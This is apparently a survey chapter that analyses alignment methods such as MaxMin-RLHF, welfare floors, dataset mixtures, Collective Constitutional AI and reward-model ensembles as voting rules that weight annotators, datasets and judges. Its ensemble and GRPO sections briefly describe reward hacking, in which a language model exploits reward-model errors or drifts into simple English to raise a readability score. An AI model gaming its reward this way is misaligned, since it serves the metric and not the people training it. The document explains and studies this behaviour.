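That zero assumes training without a KL penalty. In the running example, ordinary pooled training at β = 1 with an even starting model gives A 40%, so Ana, the worst-served annotator, gets two-thirds of her share. The gap between the proportional rule and DPO was also smaller in tests with a 3-billion-parameter language model, where GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences and sorted the outputs into groups. When the groups preferred different styles, the proportional rule reached an α of 0.50 with a win rate of 84%, and DPO reached 0.38 with a win rate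 of 85%. When the groups preferred different levels of expertise, α was 0.14 for the proportional rule and 0.13 for DPO.

### Training for the worst-off group

Proportional shares still leave a small group with a small share. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, made size irrelevant to the objective. They argued that a single reward model cannot represent diverse preferences, so they learned one for each group and trained the language model to maximize

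the lowest average score of any group − τ × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

where τ sets the strength of the penalty.

At each step, training follows the reward model of the group that is currently worst off. That group has all the weight until another group falls below it. This is the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, which ranks outcomes by how well the worst-off member fares.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are three groups whose first, second and third choices score 2, 1 and 0, as before. Without a penalty, always answering B is an optimal solution. It gives Ana and Chloe 1 point each, and because their points always add up to 2, nothing can raise both above 1. The result is the same as maximizing an average that gives Ana and Chloe half the weight each and Ben none.

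Suppose we now add 1 to all three of Chloe's scores. Shirali and colleagues showed that no comparison could detect such a change. MaxMin now produces A a third of the time and B the rest. Ana's implied weight rises to two-thirds, Ben's is one-third, and Chloe's is zero, even though A is Chloe's least favorite response. Whoever normalizes the groups' reward models therefore helps decide which group counts as worst off.

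Group size matters in practice because small groups supply little data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated one of the original movie-review experiments and found that MaxMin came close to treating the groups equally only when the minority made up at least roughly 20% of the data. Below that share, the minority's reward model was too inaccurate for training on it to help the minority much.

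Their remedy, SharedRep-RLHF, keeps the MaxMin objective but learns a set of common traits from everyone's comparisons. Each group's reward model is a different mixture of those traits, so the minority's data only has to determine the mixture. In their theory, the bound on estimation error shrinks with the square root of the whole dataset's size instead of the group's. For a group with 1% of the data, that alone would make the bound ten times smaller.

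Mukherjee and colleagues tested this with simulated groups. In the movie-review task, everyone liked concise reviews and the minority also wanted positive ones. In the mathematics task, everyone valued correct answers, but the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted detailed, Socratic ones. These are the minority's average scores:

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: SharedRep |
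|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

SharedRep helped most when the minority was very small. In mathematics, plain MaxMin did better when the minority made up 15% or more of the population. The mathematics scores also rise and fall without a clear pattern, so differences between training runs may explain part of the result. Both tasks gave the groups a trait in common, which SharedRep exploits. If a minority cares about something that nobody else values, its few comparisons have little influence on which traits the model learns, and SharedRep could miss what sets that minority apart.

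### Where the groups come from

A method can protect only the groups it identifies. Demographic categories are easy to explain and to check against a census, but the harm ratings collected by Li and colleagues suggest that they are rough proxies for values.

Developers can also infer groups from annotators' choices. Chakraborty and colleagues do this with expectation-maximization, a standard technique that alternates between estimating how likely each annotator is to belong to each group, given the groups' current reward models, and refitting those reward models using these probabilities as weights. Developers usually have to choose the number of groups in advance. If they choose two, the groups might separate people who want brief answers from people who want long ones, and a smaller division over religion would then be missed because each group would include people from both sides of it.

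An inferred group may also consist of careless annotators. Mukherjee and colleagues state as a lemma that the worst-off group is the one with the flattest preferences, that is, the one closest to indifference. This cannot hold in general, because adding a constant to a group's scores can change which group is worst off without making anyone's preferences flatter. But if indifference scores zero and every other group scores higher, a cluster of annotators who click at random would look worst off, and MaxMin would train the model for them even though they expressed no opinion.

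Dividing people into separate clusters ignores the fact that they belong to many groups at once. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the groups overlap, so a developer could name women, nurses and people over 65 and protect all three. Their algorithm needs only one comparison per user and limits the welfare loss in every named group. The data it needs grows slowly with the number of groups but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest, so protecting a group of 1% takes about ten times as much data as protecting one of 10%. In tests on coffee and synthetic ratings, it substantially reduced the worst group's loss compared with Nash learning.

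That algorithm also adapts the model's behavior to the user's groups. Different people can get different answers, so fewer disagreements have to be settled with one answer for everyone. But the developer must know a user's groups when the user asks a question, and people within a group can still disagree.

### Welfare floors

Protection can also apply to individuals. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximize a weighted average of everyone's welfare, provided nobody's welfare falls below a floor. As before, they measure welfare relative to coin flips.

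They prove that each floor acts as extra weight. If w(n) is person n's original weight, the best model under the floors also maximizes average welfare with weights

w(n) + η(n)

where η(n) is zero unless person n's floor is binding, meaning that it forces the model to do something different. The same number is the price of protection: raising that person's floor slightly costs η(n) in average welfare for each unit.

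In the running example, suppose the three annotators have equal weights and the same points as before, and each of the three pairs comes up equally often. Without floors, the model maximizes total points by following Ben's ranking, which leaves Ana worse off than coin flips would. With a floor of zero for everyone, the model still prefers B to both alternatives but flips a coin between A and C.

| Annotator | Welfare without floors | Welfare with floors | Share of weight without floors | Share of weight with floors |
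|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −1 | 0 | 33% | 43% |
| Ben | +2 | +1.5 | 33% | 29% |
| Chloe | +1 | 0 | 33% | 29% |

The floor lowers the total by half a point. It also removes Chloe's entire gain, because her preferences are the exact opposite of Ana's and neither can rise above zero without pushing the other below it.

A floor of zero avoids part of MaxMin's measurement problem, because whether someone does better than coin flips does not depend on the zero point or unit of their scores. The average that the model maximizes still depends on the unit. A developer could instead guarantee everyone what they would get under random dictatorship, or limit each person's loss to, say, 5% of the most they could have gained. Setting the highest common floor that everyone can reach gives the MaxMin rule.

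Wojtowicz and colleagues applied floors to 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset who had each given at least 20 responses. They described the model's answers by 15 features and estimated how much each annotator valued each feature. Then they calculated each annotator's welfare under the best average outcome, pooled training and an equal-weight random dictatorship. Under all three, some annotators did worse than they would have with coin flips. These annotators' preferences ran against the model's behavior across the queries as a whole, so they could belong to any demographic group. The researchers plot the distribution of welfare but do not count how many people fall below zero.

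The floors removed this harm by construction, but average welfare fell as the floors rose. Most of the loss came from a few people whose floors were binding, and everybody else would gain if one of them left the dataset. A developer who promises floors therefore has a reason not to recruit people with unusual preferences, so the promise means little unless someone outside the company can check who is in the pool.

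It is also uncertain who those people are. The fitted preferences predicted about 75% of the choices held back for testing. Wojtowicz and colleagues split each annotator's data in half and used each half to estimate how much that person's participation affects everyone else. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39. Some annotators may appear to need protection only because their preferences were poorly estimated, in which case the floor gives extra weight to an error. Before relying on floors for particular individuals, a developer should collect more comparisons from those whose floors are binding.

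With the same mathematics, a developer can also cap how much accommodating one person may worsen outcomes for everyone else. This cap reduces that person's weight relative to other people's. A floor can push the same annotator's weight up while a cap pushes it down.

### Who sets the parameters

| Method | Rule | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| DemPO | The loss's usual rule (Borda for DPO), with quota weights | Target public, attributes, tolerance, panel size |
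| Population-proportional alignment | Probability proportional to the worst head-to-head share | Sharpness, and what counts as a separate response |
| MaxMin-RLHF and SharedRep-RLHF | Best result for the worst-off group | Groups, and the zero point and unit of their scores |
| Welfare floors | Highest weighted average welfare above the floors | Original weights, floors, features, expected queries |

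In all four cases the developer makes these choices unless it delegates them. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that setting weights and floors concentrates power, but note that pooled training already sets weights according to who happens to enter the labeling pool. If the weights and floors are explicit, critics can at least dispute them.

Even after the population weights are set, the choice of voting rule can change which response wins. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, simulated juries of 30 reward models with moral outlooks from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, and had them vote on responses to three questions. When all jurors came from one century, four voting rules usually picked the same response. With equal numbers from each century, the rules agreed on only one question. On the other two, the rules based on first choices picked the sixteenth-century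 jury's favorite, while Borda and Copeland picked the twentieth-century jury's. Freedman wrote the jurors' values by hand, so the experiment illustrates a possibility but is little evidence of how often real juries would split this way.

Population weights also go out of date. DemPO's demographic targets come mostly from 2020 estimates, and opinions can change even when demographics do not. Freedman proposes recruiting new annotators at regular intervals and dropping the oldest. If opinion moves by at most δ between rounds and the jury keeps the last ω rounds, the delay adds at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the gap between the jury and the current public. With yearly recruitment and a nine-year window, that is up to four years' worth of change. A shorter window reduces the delay but leaves fewer jurors, so the developer also has to decide how much noise to accept for a more current sample.

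## Weight by institution: datasets, data suppliers and rule writers

Many developers train on comparisons from several organizations. They buy some from data suppliers, download others and generate more with AI judges. The datasets' shares of the training mixture are another set of voting weights. The people who write instructions for annotators and AI judges have a different kind of power, because they influence how those annotators and judges vote.

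### Mixing datasets is a two-stage vote

Let m(d) be dataset d's share of the training mixture, and p(d; y, z) the share of its comparisons that y wins against z. If every dataset covers the same pairs in the same proportions, the reward model is fitted to

p(y, z) = Σ over datasets d of m(d) × p(d; y, z)

An annotator's weight is their share of the dataset multiplied by the dataset's share of the mixture. When only one dataset covers a subject, its annotators' preferences determine what the model learns about that subject, as with Chloe's medication prompts.

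A dataset's share need not match its size, because a developer can repeat a small dataset or use only part of a large one. Federations face the same choice. In the United States, every state has two senators, but seats in the House of Representatives depend on population. Suppose a developer mixes MultiPref, with 41,844 labels from 227 annotators (the higher of two published counts), and Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603:

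| How the developer sets the shares | MultiPref | Community Alignment | Average MultiPref annotator's weight, relative to a Community Alignment annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for datasets | 50% | 50% | 15.9 times |
| By number of comparisons | 15% | 85% | 2.8 times |
| By number of annotators | 6% | 94% | Equal |

Equal shares sound neutral, but here they give people in the smaller dataset almost sixteen times the weight of people in the larger one.

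Publishers can also change the result by settling disagreements among annotators before they release the data. Suppose three equally sized datasets cover the same pair of responses, and 55%, 55% and 10% of their annotators prefer the first response. It has 40% support across all the annotators, so it loses. If each publisher releases only its majority verdict, two of the three datasets favor the first response and it wins. Presidential candidates can win the US Electoral College while losing the popular vote for much the same reason.

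### A dataset's share and its power

If a developer averages the labels, each dataset's influence is proportional to its share. If the developer instead decides each shared comparison by weighted majority, a dataset's influence depends on which combinations of datasets form a majority.

*Banzhaf power* measures this as the fraction of the other voters' possible vote combinations in which one voter's choice decides the outcome. The lawyer John Banzhaf used it in the 1960s to criticize weighted voting in local government. In 1964, for example, North Hempstead had 21 of the 115 votes on the board of Nassau County, New York, but could never change the result of a simple majority vote.

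Suppose three datasets have shares of 45%, 35% and 20%. Any two form a majority, so each dataset decides the outcome whenever the other two conflict. The other two conflict in two of their four possible combinations, so each dataset has a power of 50%. If the shares are 55%, 30% and 15%, the largest dataset always decides the outcome.

| Dataset's share | Banzhaf power under weighted majority | Change in the average if the dataset reverses its vote |
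|---|---|---|
| 45% | 50% | 45 points |
| 35% | 50% | 35 points |
| 20% | 50% | 20 points |
| | | |
| 55% | 100% | 55 points |
| 30% | 0% | 30 points |
| 15% | 0% | 15 points |

The calculation assumes that every combination of votes is equally likely, which may not be true of real datasets. If the two smaller datasets in the first mixture always agreed, the one with 45% would never change the outcome.

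Ordinary pooled training averages the labels, but a large β again brings the result close to majority rule. If two responses start out equally likely and 55% of the labels favor one of them, the trained model gives that response 98% of the time at β = 20. The largest dataset in the second mixture could then determine nearly every answer on which it disagrees with both of the others.

### Inside a large open mixture

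In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected an open mixture of 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. They kept 26 million and trained eight reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss. Some of the sources are themselves mixtures, such as Preference 700K, which combines eight earlier sources. An annotator's weight can therefore depend on shares at three or more levels.

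The paper breaks the data down by task and language but does not give each source's share. Over 95% of the comparisons are in English, and information seeking and coding make up 73%. Liu and colleagues put all comparisons that originally had human labels into the first stage of their process, which used fewer than a million comparisons. Even including the 80,000 comparisons that started the process, people supplied the original labels for at most about 4% of the final 26 million. The paper also describes over 99% of the collection as synthetic, but that figure refers to prompts and responses, not labels.

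Removing duplicates from the mixture also changed how preferences were counted. Liu and colleagues kept only one record for each combination of conversation, preferred response and rejected response. If ten sources prefer P to Q and one prefers Q to P, this leaves one record on each side, so a ten-to-one majority becomes a tie. The paper does not report how often sources overlapped in this way.

Two further checks determined which comparisons to keep from the much larger second stage. In one, a comparison passed if the best current reward model agreed with its original label. If they disagreed, a group of language models made the final judgment. The result is the same as a majority vote among the original label, the reward model and the group of language models, so each of the three has a Banzhaf power of 50%. But these votes were not independent, because Liu and colleagues had trained the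 reward model on labels from language models.

The other check used a "gold" reward model trained only on human-verified comparisons. An original label passed if the gold model and either the language models or the best current reward model agreed with it. The gold model could therefore veto any label. Its Banzhaf power was 75%, compared with 25% each for the language models and the other reward model. About 5 million comparisons passed this way. People thus had more influence through the filter than their small share of the labels suggests.

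That influence wasn't entirely independent of AI either. Language models wrote a guideline for each comparison, and human annotators applied it, sometimes after editing it. The annotators could also consult language models and search engines. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this constrained procedure "may not fully capture minority preferences". The procedure also prioritized comparisons that language models had classified as objective and uncontroversial, and annotators discarded comparisons they could not decide.

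### An AI labeler is one contributor

An AI judge can produce millions of labels, but they all come from the same judge. Suppose a developer adds 9,000 comparisons labeled by one AI judge to the 1,000 from Ana, Ben and Chloe. The AI judge now has 90% of the weight. The dataset is ten times as large, but its effective number of voters falls from 2.17 to 1.23.

Using several models to label comparisons may add some diversity, though the models can share training data and biases. A developer who reports only the total number of comparisons conceals how concentrated their sources are. The model and version that produced each label matter as much as the annotator's identity does for human data.

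Developers usually train AI judges on earlier human or AI preferences, so a company that uses another company's model as a judge imports some of the other company's choices. Liu and colleagues used models from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba. Dataset counts can't show how much weight each company's earlier annotators retain in the resulting labels.

### Power over the question and the options

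The people who write the instructions can change which option wins without changing anyone's weight. In the running example, B's lead depends on how often it is compared with C, which has no chance of winning. If the guidelines prohibit C and the developer removes it from the comparison pool, A wins.

Guidelines also determine what annotators are voting on. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) recounts that OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Given the same two responses, the same person could reasonably choose one under the first instruction and the other under the second.

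Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how much principles leave to annotators' judgment. They asked GPT-4o which of two responses better followed each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". They compared GPT-4o's answers with human choices in two safety datasets, Anthropic's harmlessness data and PKU-SafeRLHF.

In 15 to 20% of the pairs, at least two principles favored different responses, so an annotator who chose a response also had to choose between principles. In other pairs, none of the principles favored either response, so they gave the annotator no guidance. In the remaining pairs, which the researchers counted as a consensus, at least one principle favored a response and none opposed it.

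Annotators went against the consensus in 28.9% of such cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU's general preferences. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong. A consensus could consist of one principle in favor and twenty neutral ones, and GPT-4o could misjudge any of them. The annotators also weren't working from this list, so someone who went against the consensus might have made a mistake or might have cared about a principle that wasn't on it. The result shows only that the annotators' choices often conflicted with these principles as GPT-4o applied them.

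The researchers estimated a weight for each principle from how often people sided with it when it conflicted with others. They again used the Bradley-Terry model, with principles in place of responses. In Anthropic's data, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty ranked near the top, while helpfulness and free speech ranked near the bottom, partly because the part of the dataset they used was about harmlessness.

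PKU's data give more direct evidence that the question matters, because its annotators judged which response was better overall, which was more helpful and which was safer. The ranking of principles implied by the helpfulness judgments differed from the one implied by the overall judgments on 26% of pairs, and the ranking implied by the safety judgments differed on 32%.

A developer can overrule annotators by dropping labels that violate the guidelines, or by replacing the annotators with an AI judge. Using an AI judge still leaves room for discretion. In Anthropic's data, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each ordered between 35% and 53% of the pairs of principles differently from the human annotators. If the guidelines don't specify what to do when principles conflict, the choice of judge helps determine which principle takes priority.

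### Principles as voters

Constitutional AI makes the rule writers' influence easier to analyze. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that the model uses one principle from the constitution each time it compares two responses. Each comparison is therefore a random dictatorship of principles. Over many comparisons, the labels average out as they do with randomly drawn human labelers, so the reward model's target rule is a Borda count with the principles as voters.

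If every principle is equally likely to be drawn, the authors can double an idea's weight by writing it twice. The constitution Anthropic had published for Claude by 2023 used the word "harmless" six times. The principles overlapped in other ways too, so counting them doesn't show each idea's weight. The judge still has discretion, since it decides what "harmless" means in each case and may have to choose between responses when the drawn principle favors neither.

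### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked members of the public to help write a constitution. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that they recruited 1,002 US adults, representative of the population by age, gender, income and geography. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because such participants had caused data problems in a pilot.

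Participants used Polis, an online platform where people agree, disagree or pass on one another's statements. They had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them directly inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. After moderation, 275 statements remained.

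The researchers didn't rank these by the total number of people who agreed. Polis first grouped participants with similar voting records, which produced two groups of 708 and 386 people. (These add up to more than the 1,002 participants reported.) Each statement then received a score for *group-aware consensus*:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

This resembles a federal system that gives two units equal standing despite their different sizes. At similar levels of agreement, one vote from the smaller group moves the score about 1.8 times as far as one from the larger. A statement accepted by 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller has about 76% support overall, but its score is 0.38.

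The effective cutoff was 0.723. If one group agreed unanimously, at least 72% of the other still had to agree. If support was equal in both groups, each needed 85% agreement. This threshold was much stricter than a simple majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Either group could block a statement but could not get one adopted alone. A minority spread across both groups did not have this veto.

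The scores were also imprecise. If the votes were spread evenly over the 275 statements, each statement received about 139, including about 49 from the smaller group, and a score near the cutoff had a standard error of roughly 0.05. The median statement scored 0.70, so chance probably decided whether some statements were included.

Huang and colleagues made many of the other decisions themselves. They chose the cutoff so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests a constitution couldn't fulfill, such as reporting illegal activity. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions that began "Choose the response that". Sana and colleagues later used the public constitution as a 75-clause test of their models.

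Merging kept an idea from gaining weight just because many people had submitted versions of it. But if the principles are drawn with equal probability, merging two into one also cuts their combined weight roughly in half. Once a statement was included, its votes didn't affect its weight, so one that barely passed counted as much as one that nearly everybody supported. Huang and colleagues considered drawing principles in proportion to their scores instead. They published the data and explained the choices, which makes this process much easier to examine than most, but the public still had less control than the vote total might suggest.

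The researchers trained one model with the public constitution and another with Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models scored about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested.

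The model also reflected the opinions of every US political group slightly less well, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this happened because it declined to answer political questions more often. This needn't be a failure, since people can agree that a chatbot should be impartial without wanting it to repeat their opinions.

Nobody directly measured whether the model followed the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how far a constitutional model follows any specific principle. Participants also didn't vote on how to resolve conflicts between principles. Huang and colleagues left those decisions to the model and acknowledged that such decisions need much more human input.

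### From public votes to public consultation

Some of the public's input probably reached a commercial model. For Claude 3, Anthropic added a principle on disability rights, which Chalkidis thinks most likely came from this project.

OpenAI has since consulted the public about its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it uses the document as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI later surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the Model Spec. Respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI adopted changes based on the disagreements.

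In Coyne's terms, this treats the participants' views as evidence rather than authority. The participants could persuade OpenAI to change a rule, but OpenAI decided what to do with their answers. Broad agreement with an existing document is also weaker than a mandate to write it, because the company has already chosen which rules people react to. Collective Constitutional AI gave participants more power over the agenda by letting them propose statements, though the researchers still moderated those statements.

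Company staff remain important authors of AI constitutions. Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, describes himself as an Anthropic employee who helped write Claude's constitution. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, calls such documents alignment's "highest-leverage point" and argues that regulating their contents would raise First Amendment problems. If that is right, US companies will probably continue to decide how much power to give the public.

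### What developers disclose

Chalkidis examined public documents for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, covering releases up to August 2025. The ten questions about each family included who chose the objectives, how the developer selected annotators, how much preference data it collected and how it filtered that data.

Development teams, acting for their companies, appear to have set the objectives in every case, but half of the families had no explicit statement about who decided. Developers rarely explained how to rank conflicting objectives. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta provided high-quality information about their early projects, and disclosure declined sharply or stopped in later releases. The documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4 do not explain whether or how the companies used human preference data.

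The weight of data suppliers is especially hard to assess. OpenAI hired InstructGPT's labelers through Upwork and Scale AI, and Anthropic states in later documents that several data-work platforms engage and manage its workers. A supplier can affect the electorate through recruitment, pay and task allocation. To estimate a supplier's weight, an auditor would need its share of the comparisons left after filtering, which Anthropic's later documents don't provide.

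The survey relies on one researcher's reading of public documents, so it cannot show what companies did internally. A company may have careful procedures that it doesn't describe, but outsiders cannot check them. Publishing a constitution only partly solves this problem, because readers can see which principles the company chose but not whether the constitution produced 5% or 95% of the preference labels.

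## Weight by ensemble member: combining several reward models or judges

A developer may score each response with several reward models or AI judges and merge their scores into the single number that training uses. The group is called an *ensemble*, its models are *members*, and the formula that merges their scores is a *combiner*. Volume weights, quotas and mixture shares act on the data before a reward model exists, whereas a combiner acts every time the language model writes a response in training. It can therefore undo a balance the developer set up in the data.

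### Repeated measurements or representatives

Ensemble members can be repeated measurements of one target. Every reward model contains errors, and a language model trained against it for long enough tends to find responses that score well only because of those errors. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimization. If several reward models estimate the same thing with different errors, disagreement about a response is a sign that at least one is wrong.

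An ensemble can also have one model for each annotator, community or goal. Disagreement between the models then reflects a real conflict between the people or goals they represent, and the rule for combining their outputs determines which side prevails.

The early ensembles for language models were the measuring kind. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) copied one pretrained model several times, gave each copy a new, randomly initialized final layer, and fine-tuned it on a random half of the comparisons, with each comparison counted twice. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combined three reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and also tried more efficient versions in which the members shared most of their parameters.

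Ensemble members like these all learn from the same annotators. Suppose a developer trains a hundred reward models on random halves of the comparisons from Ana, Ben and Chloe. Ana supplies about 60% of each half, so about 95 of the models would rank B first, as the pooled model does, and about five would rank A first by chance. Averaging all hundred removes this sampling noise but leaves Ana with 60% of the weight. If the developer instead trains one model on each annotator's comparisons, the ensemble has only three members, but each annotator has one vote in three. The number of members therefore doesn't show an auditor how annotators are weighted unless the auditor also knows what data each member was trained on.

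### Combiners as voting rules

Chourasia and Singla (2019), in *Unifying Ensemble Methods for Q-learning via Social Choice Theory*, matched methods of combining value estimates to voting rules. They studied an older kind of reinforcement learning, in which several estimates of each action's value together determine a program's next action. They treated the estimates as voters and the actions as candidates. If each estimate votes for its best action, the result is plurality rule, where the most first choices win. Adding up ranks gives the Borda count. Averaging the values amounts to summing utilities, which they call "majority judgment", although that name usually refers to a rule based on medians. Following one randomly drawn estimate is a random dictatorship, except that the algorithm keeps the same estimate for a whole episode.

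The choice of rule made a large difference. In one maze, where the highest possible reward was close to 1, the random draw earned 0.90, plurality 0.53 and averaging 0.10. But a program earns more in those mazes by trying many different things, so the result doesn't support combining reward models by random draw.

The same correspondence holds for reward models. Suppose three members score the responses A, B and C like this:

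| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Member 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

**The mean** gives A 0.67, B 0.57 and C 0.40, so A wins. This rule sums the members' utilities and divides by three, so a large score gap from one member can outweigh small opposing gaps from the other two.

**The minimum** gives A 0.1, B 0.5 and C 0, so B wins. Each member has a veto, because a response can't score higher than the lowest score any member gives it. Training for the worst-off group is similar but uses each group's average over all responses. A model that alternated between A and C could therefore satisfy everyone on average, but taking the minimum for each response separately would not reward that.

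**The mean minus λ times the variance** gives A 0.667 − 0.243λ and B 0.567 − 0.003λ. A wins if λ is below 0.42, and B wins if it is higher. The rule acts as a partial veto, which gets stronger as λ increases. An unusually high score also increases the variance, so lowering that score can improve the combined result. At λ = 1, C gets 0.12, but it would get 0.16 if member 3 lowered its score for C from 1.0 to 0.8.

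**The median** gives A 0.9, B 0.6 and C 0.2. If two of the three members give similar scores, the median lies between those scores or equals one of them, so the third member cannot move it far. Rank sums, with two points for a first place and one for a second, give A 4, B 3 and C 2. A also wins under head-to-head majority rule, because two of the three members prefer it to B and two prefer it to C.

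### How much pessimism

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) defined the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty as ways to train a language model against an ensemble. It treats the members as measurements. If one member overrates a bad response, the language model may be able to exploit that error under the mean, but not under the minimum if at least one other member does not overrate the response.

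Early results mostly favored some pessimism. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the 2023 paper and another by Eisenstein and colleagues as finding that pessimistic combiners reduced reward hacking. However, Eisenstein's team also found that the minimum could do worse than the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were too alike. Zhang and colleagues found that ensembles beat a single reward model, but that subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean made little difference.

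Hahami and colleagues show that all three combiners come from one formula:

combined score = −τ × log(average over members of e^(−score/τ))

This approaches the mean as τ grows and the minimum as τ approaches zero. In the example, A wins when τ is above about 0.86 and B wins below that. The variance penalty, with λ = 1/(2τ), matches the formula exactly if the scores follow a bell curve. Otherwise it can overshoot. At λ = 3, A's combined score is −0.06, which no weighting of the members could produce because the lowest score any of them gave A is 0.1. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few members, with a typical error of about 71% for five. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the penalty as the default for small ensembles, because finer corrections would be even noisier.

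Pessimism helps only if the members make different mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that in the 2022 experiments, disagreement among members was only weakly related to how wrong they were, and that the researchers partly blamed this on all the members starting from the same language model. If all the members share a bias, taking the minimum score won't reveal it, just as checking agreement among annotators won't reveal a bias they share.

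When ensemble members represent people, choosing pessimism means choosing a voting rule, which needs a justification other than robustness to reward hacking. A penalty on disagreement steers the model away from responses that divide the members and towards responses like B, which is everyone's second choice. That makes sense for instructions that could hurt someone, where a single well-founded objection should count for a lot. For questions of taste, it biases the model towards bland responses.

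### How scale turns into weight

Multiplying all of member 3's scores by ten preserves its ranking and the relative sizes of its gaps, but changes the results of several of the combiners. *Standardizing* a member means subtracting its average score from each of its scores and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all members have the same spread.

| Combiner | Voting counterpart | Winner | Winner with member 3 multiplied by ten |
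|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Sum of utilities | A | C |
| Minimum | Veto for each member | B | A |
| Mean minus λ × variance | Partial veto | A, or B if λ is above 0.42 | C, then B, then A as λ rises |
| Median | Median rule | A | A |
| Rank sum | Borda count | A | A |
| Head-to-head majorities | Copeland rule | A | A |
| One member drawn at random | Random dictatorship | A 67%, C 33% | A 67%, C 33% |
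| Mean of standardized scores | Sum of rescaled utilities | A | A |

The mean now selects the response that member 3 scores highest. Under the minimum, member 3 no longer vetoes A, because its score for A has risen from 0.1 to 1.0.

Differences like this arise easily because the size of the score gaps in a Bradley-Terry reward model depends on how consistent the annotators were and how long training lasted, while AI judges use whatever scale their prompt specifies. Averaging raw scores therefore assigns weights that the developer did not choose, much as pooled training does through comparison counts. The zero point is also arbitrary, as it was in training for the worst-off group. Adding 1 to all of member 3's scores would again change the winner under the minimum from B to A.

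### Group-relative policy optimization

The same problem occurs in group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm. For each prompt, the language model writes a group of responses, and each response receives a score from every reward. Developers usually add these scores together first. The algorithm then computes each response's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average total from the response's total and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's totals. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

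If A, B and C are the group and the three members are the rewards, the advantages are +1.11, +0.20 and −1.31. Multiplying member 3's scores by ten changes the advantages to −1.18, −0.08 and +1.26. Member 3's own standardized scores are −1.18, −0.09 and +1.27, so training now follows member 3 almost exactly. Dividing by the standard deviation returns the total to a normal size, but it shrinks all three members by the same factor, so their shares of the total remain as unequal as before.

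*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The standard deviations are computed within each group of responses to the same prompt, so the members' weights change from prompt to prompt. A reward that gives every response in a group the same score has no influence on that prompt, however high the score.

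In their translation experiment, they trained models to turn English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary GRPO raised the readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. The model made its output more readable by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually it answered in simple English instead. GPT-4o-mini, which judged overall quality, rated its translations better than the untrained model's only 36% of the time. When the researchers standardized each reward separately, that share was 69%, with accuracy at 0.66 and readability at 0.69.

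### GDPO: standardize, then add

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, January 2026) proposed nearly the same remedy. It standardizes each reward within the group, adds the results, then rescales the sum across the whole batch of prompts so that extra rewards do not make the updates larger. In the example, A wins with or without the factor of ten.

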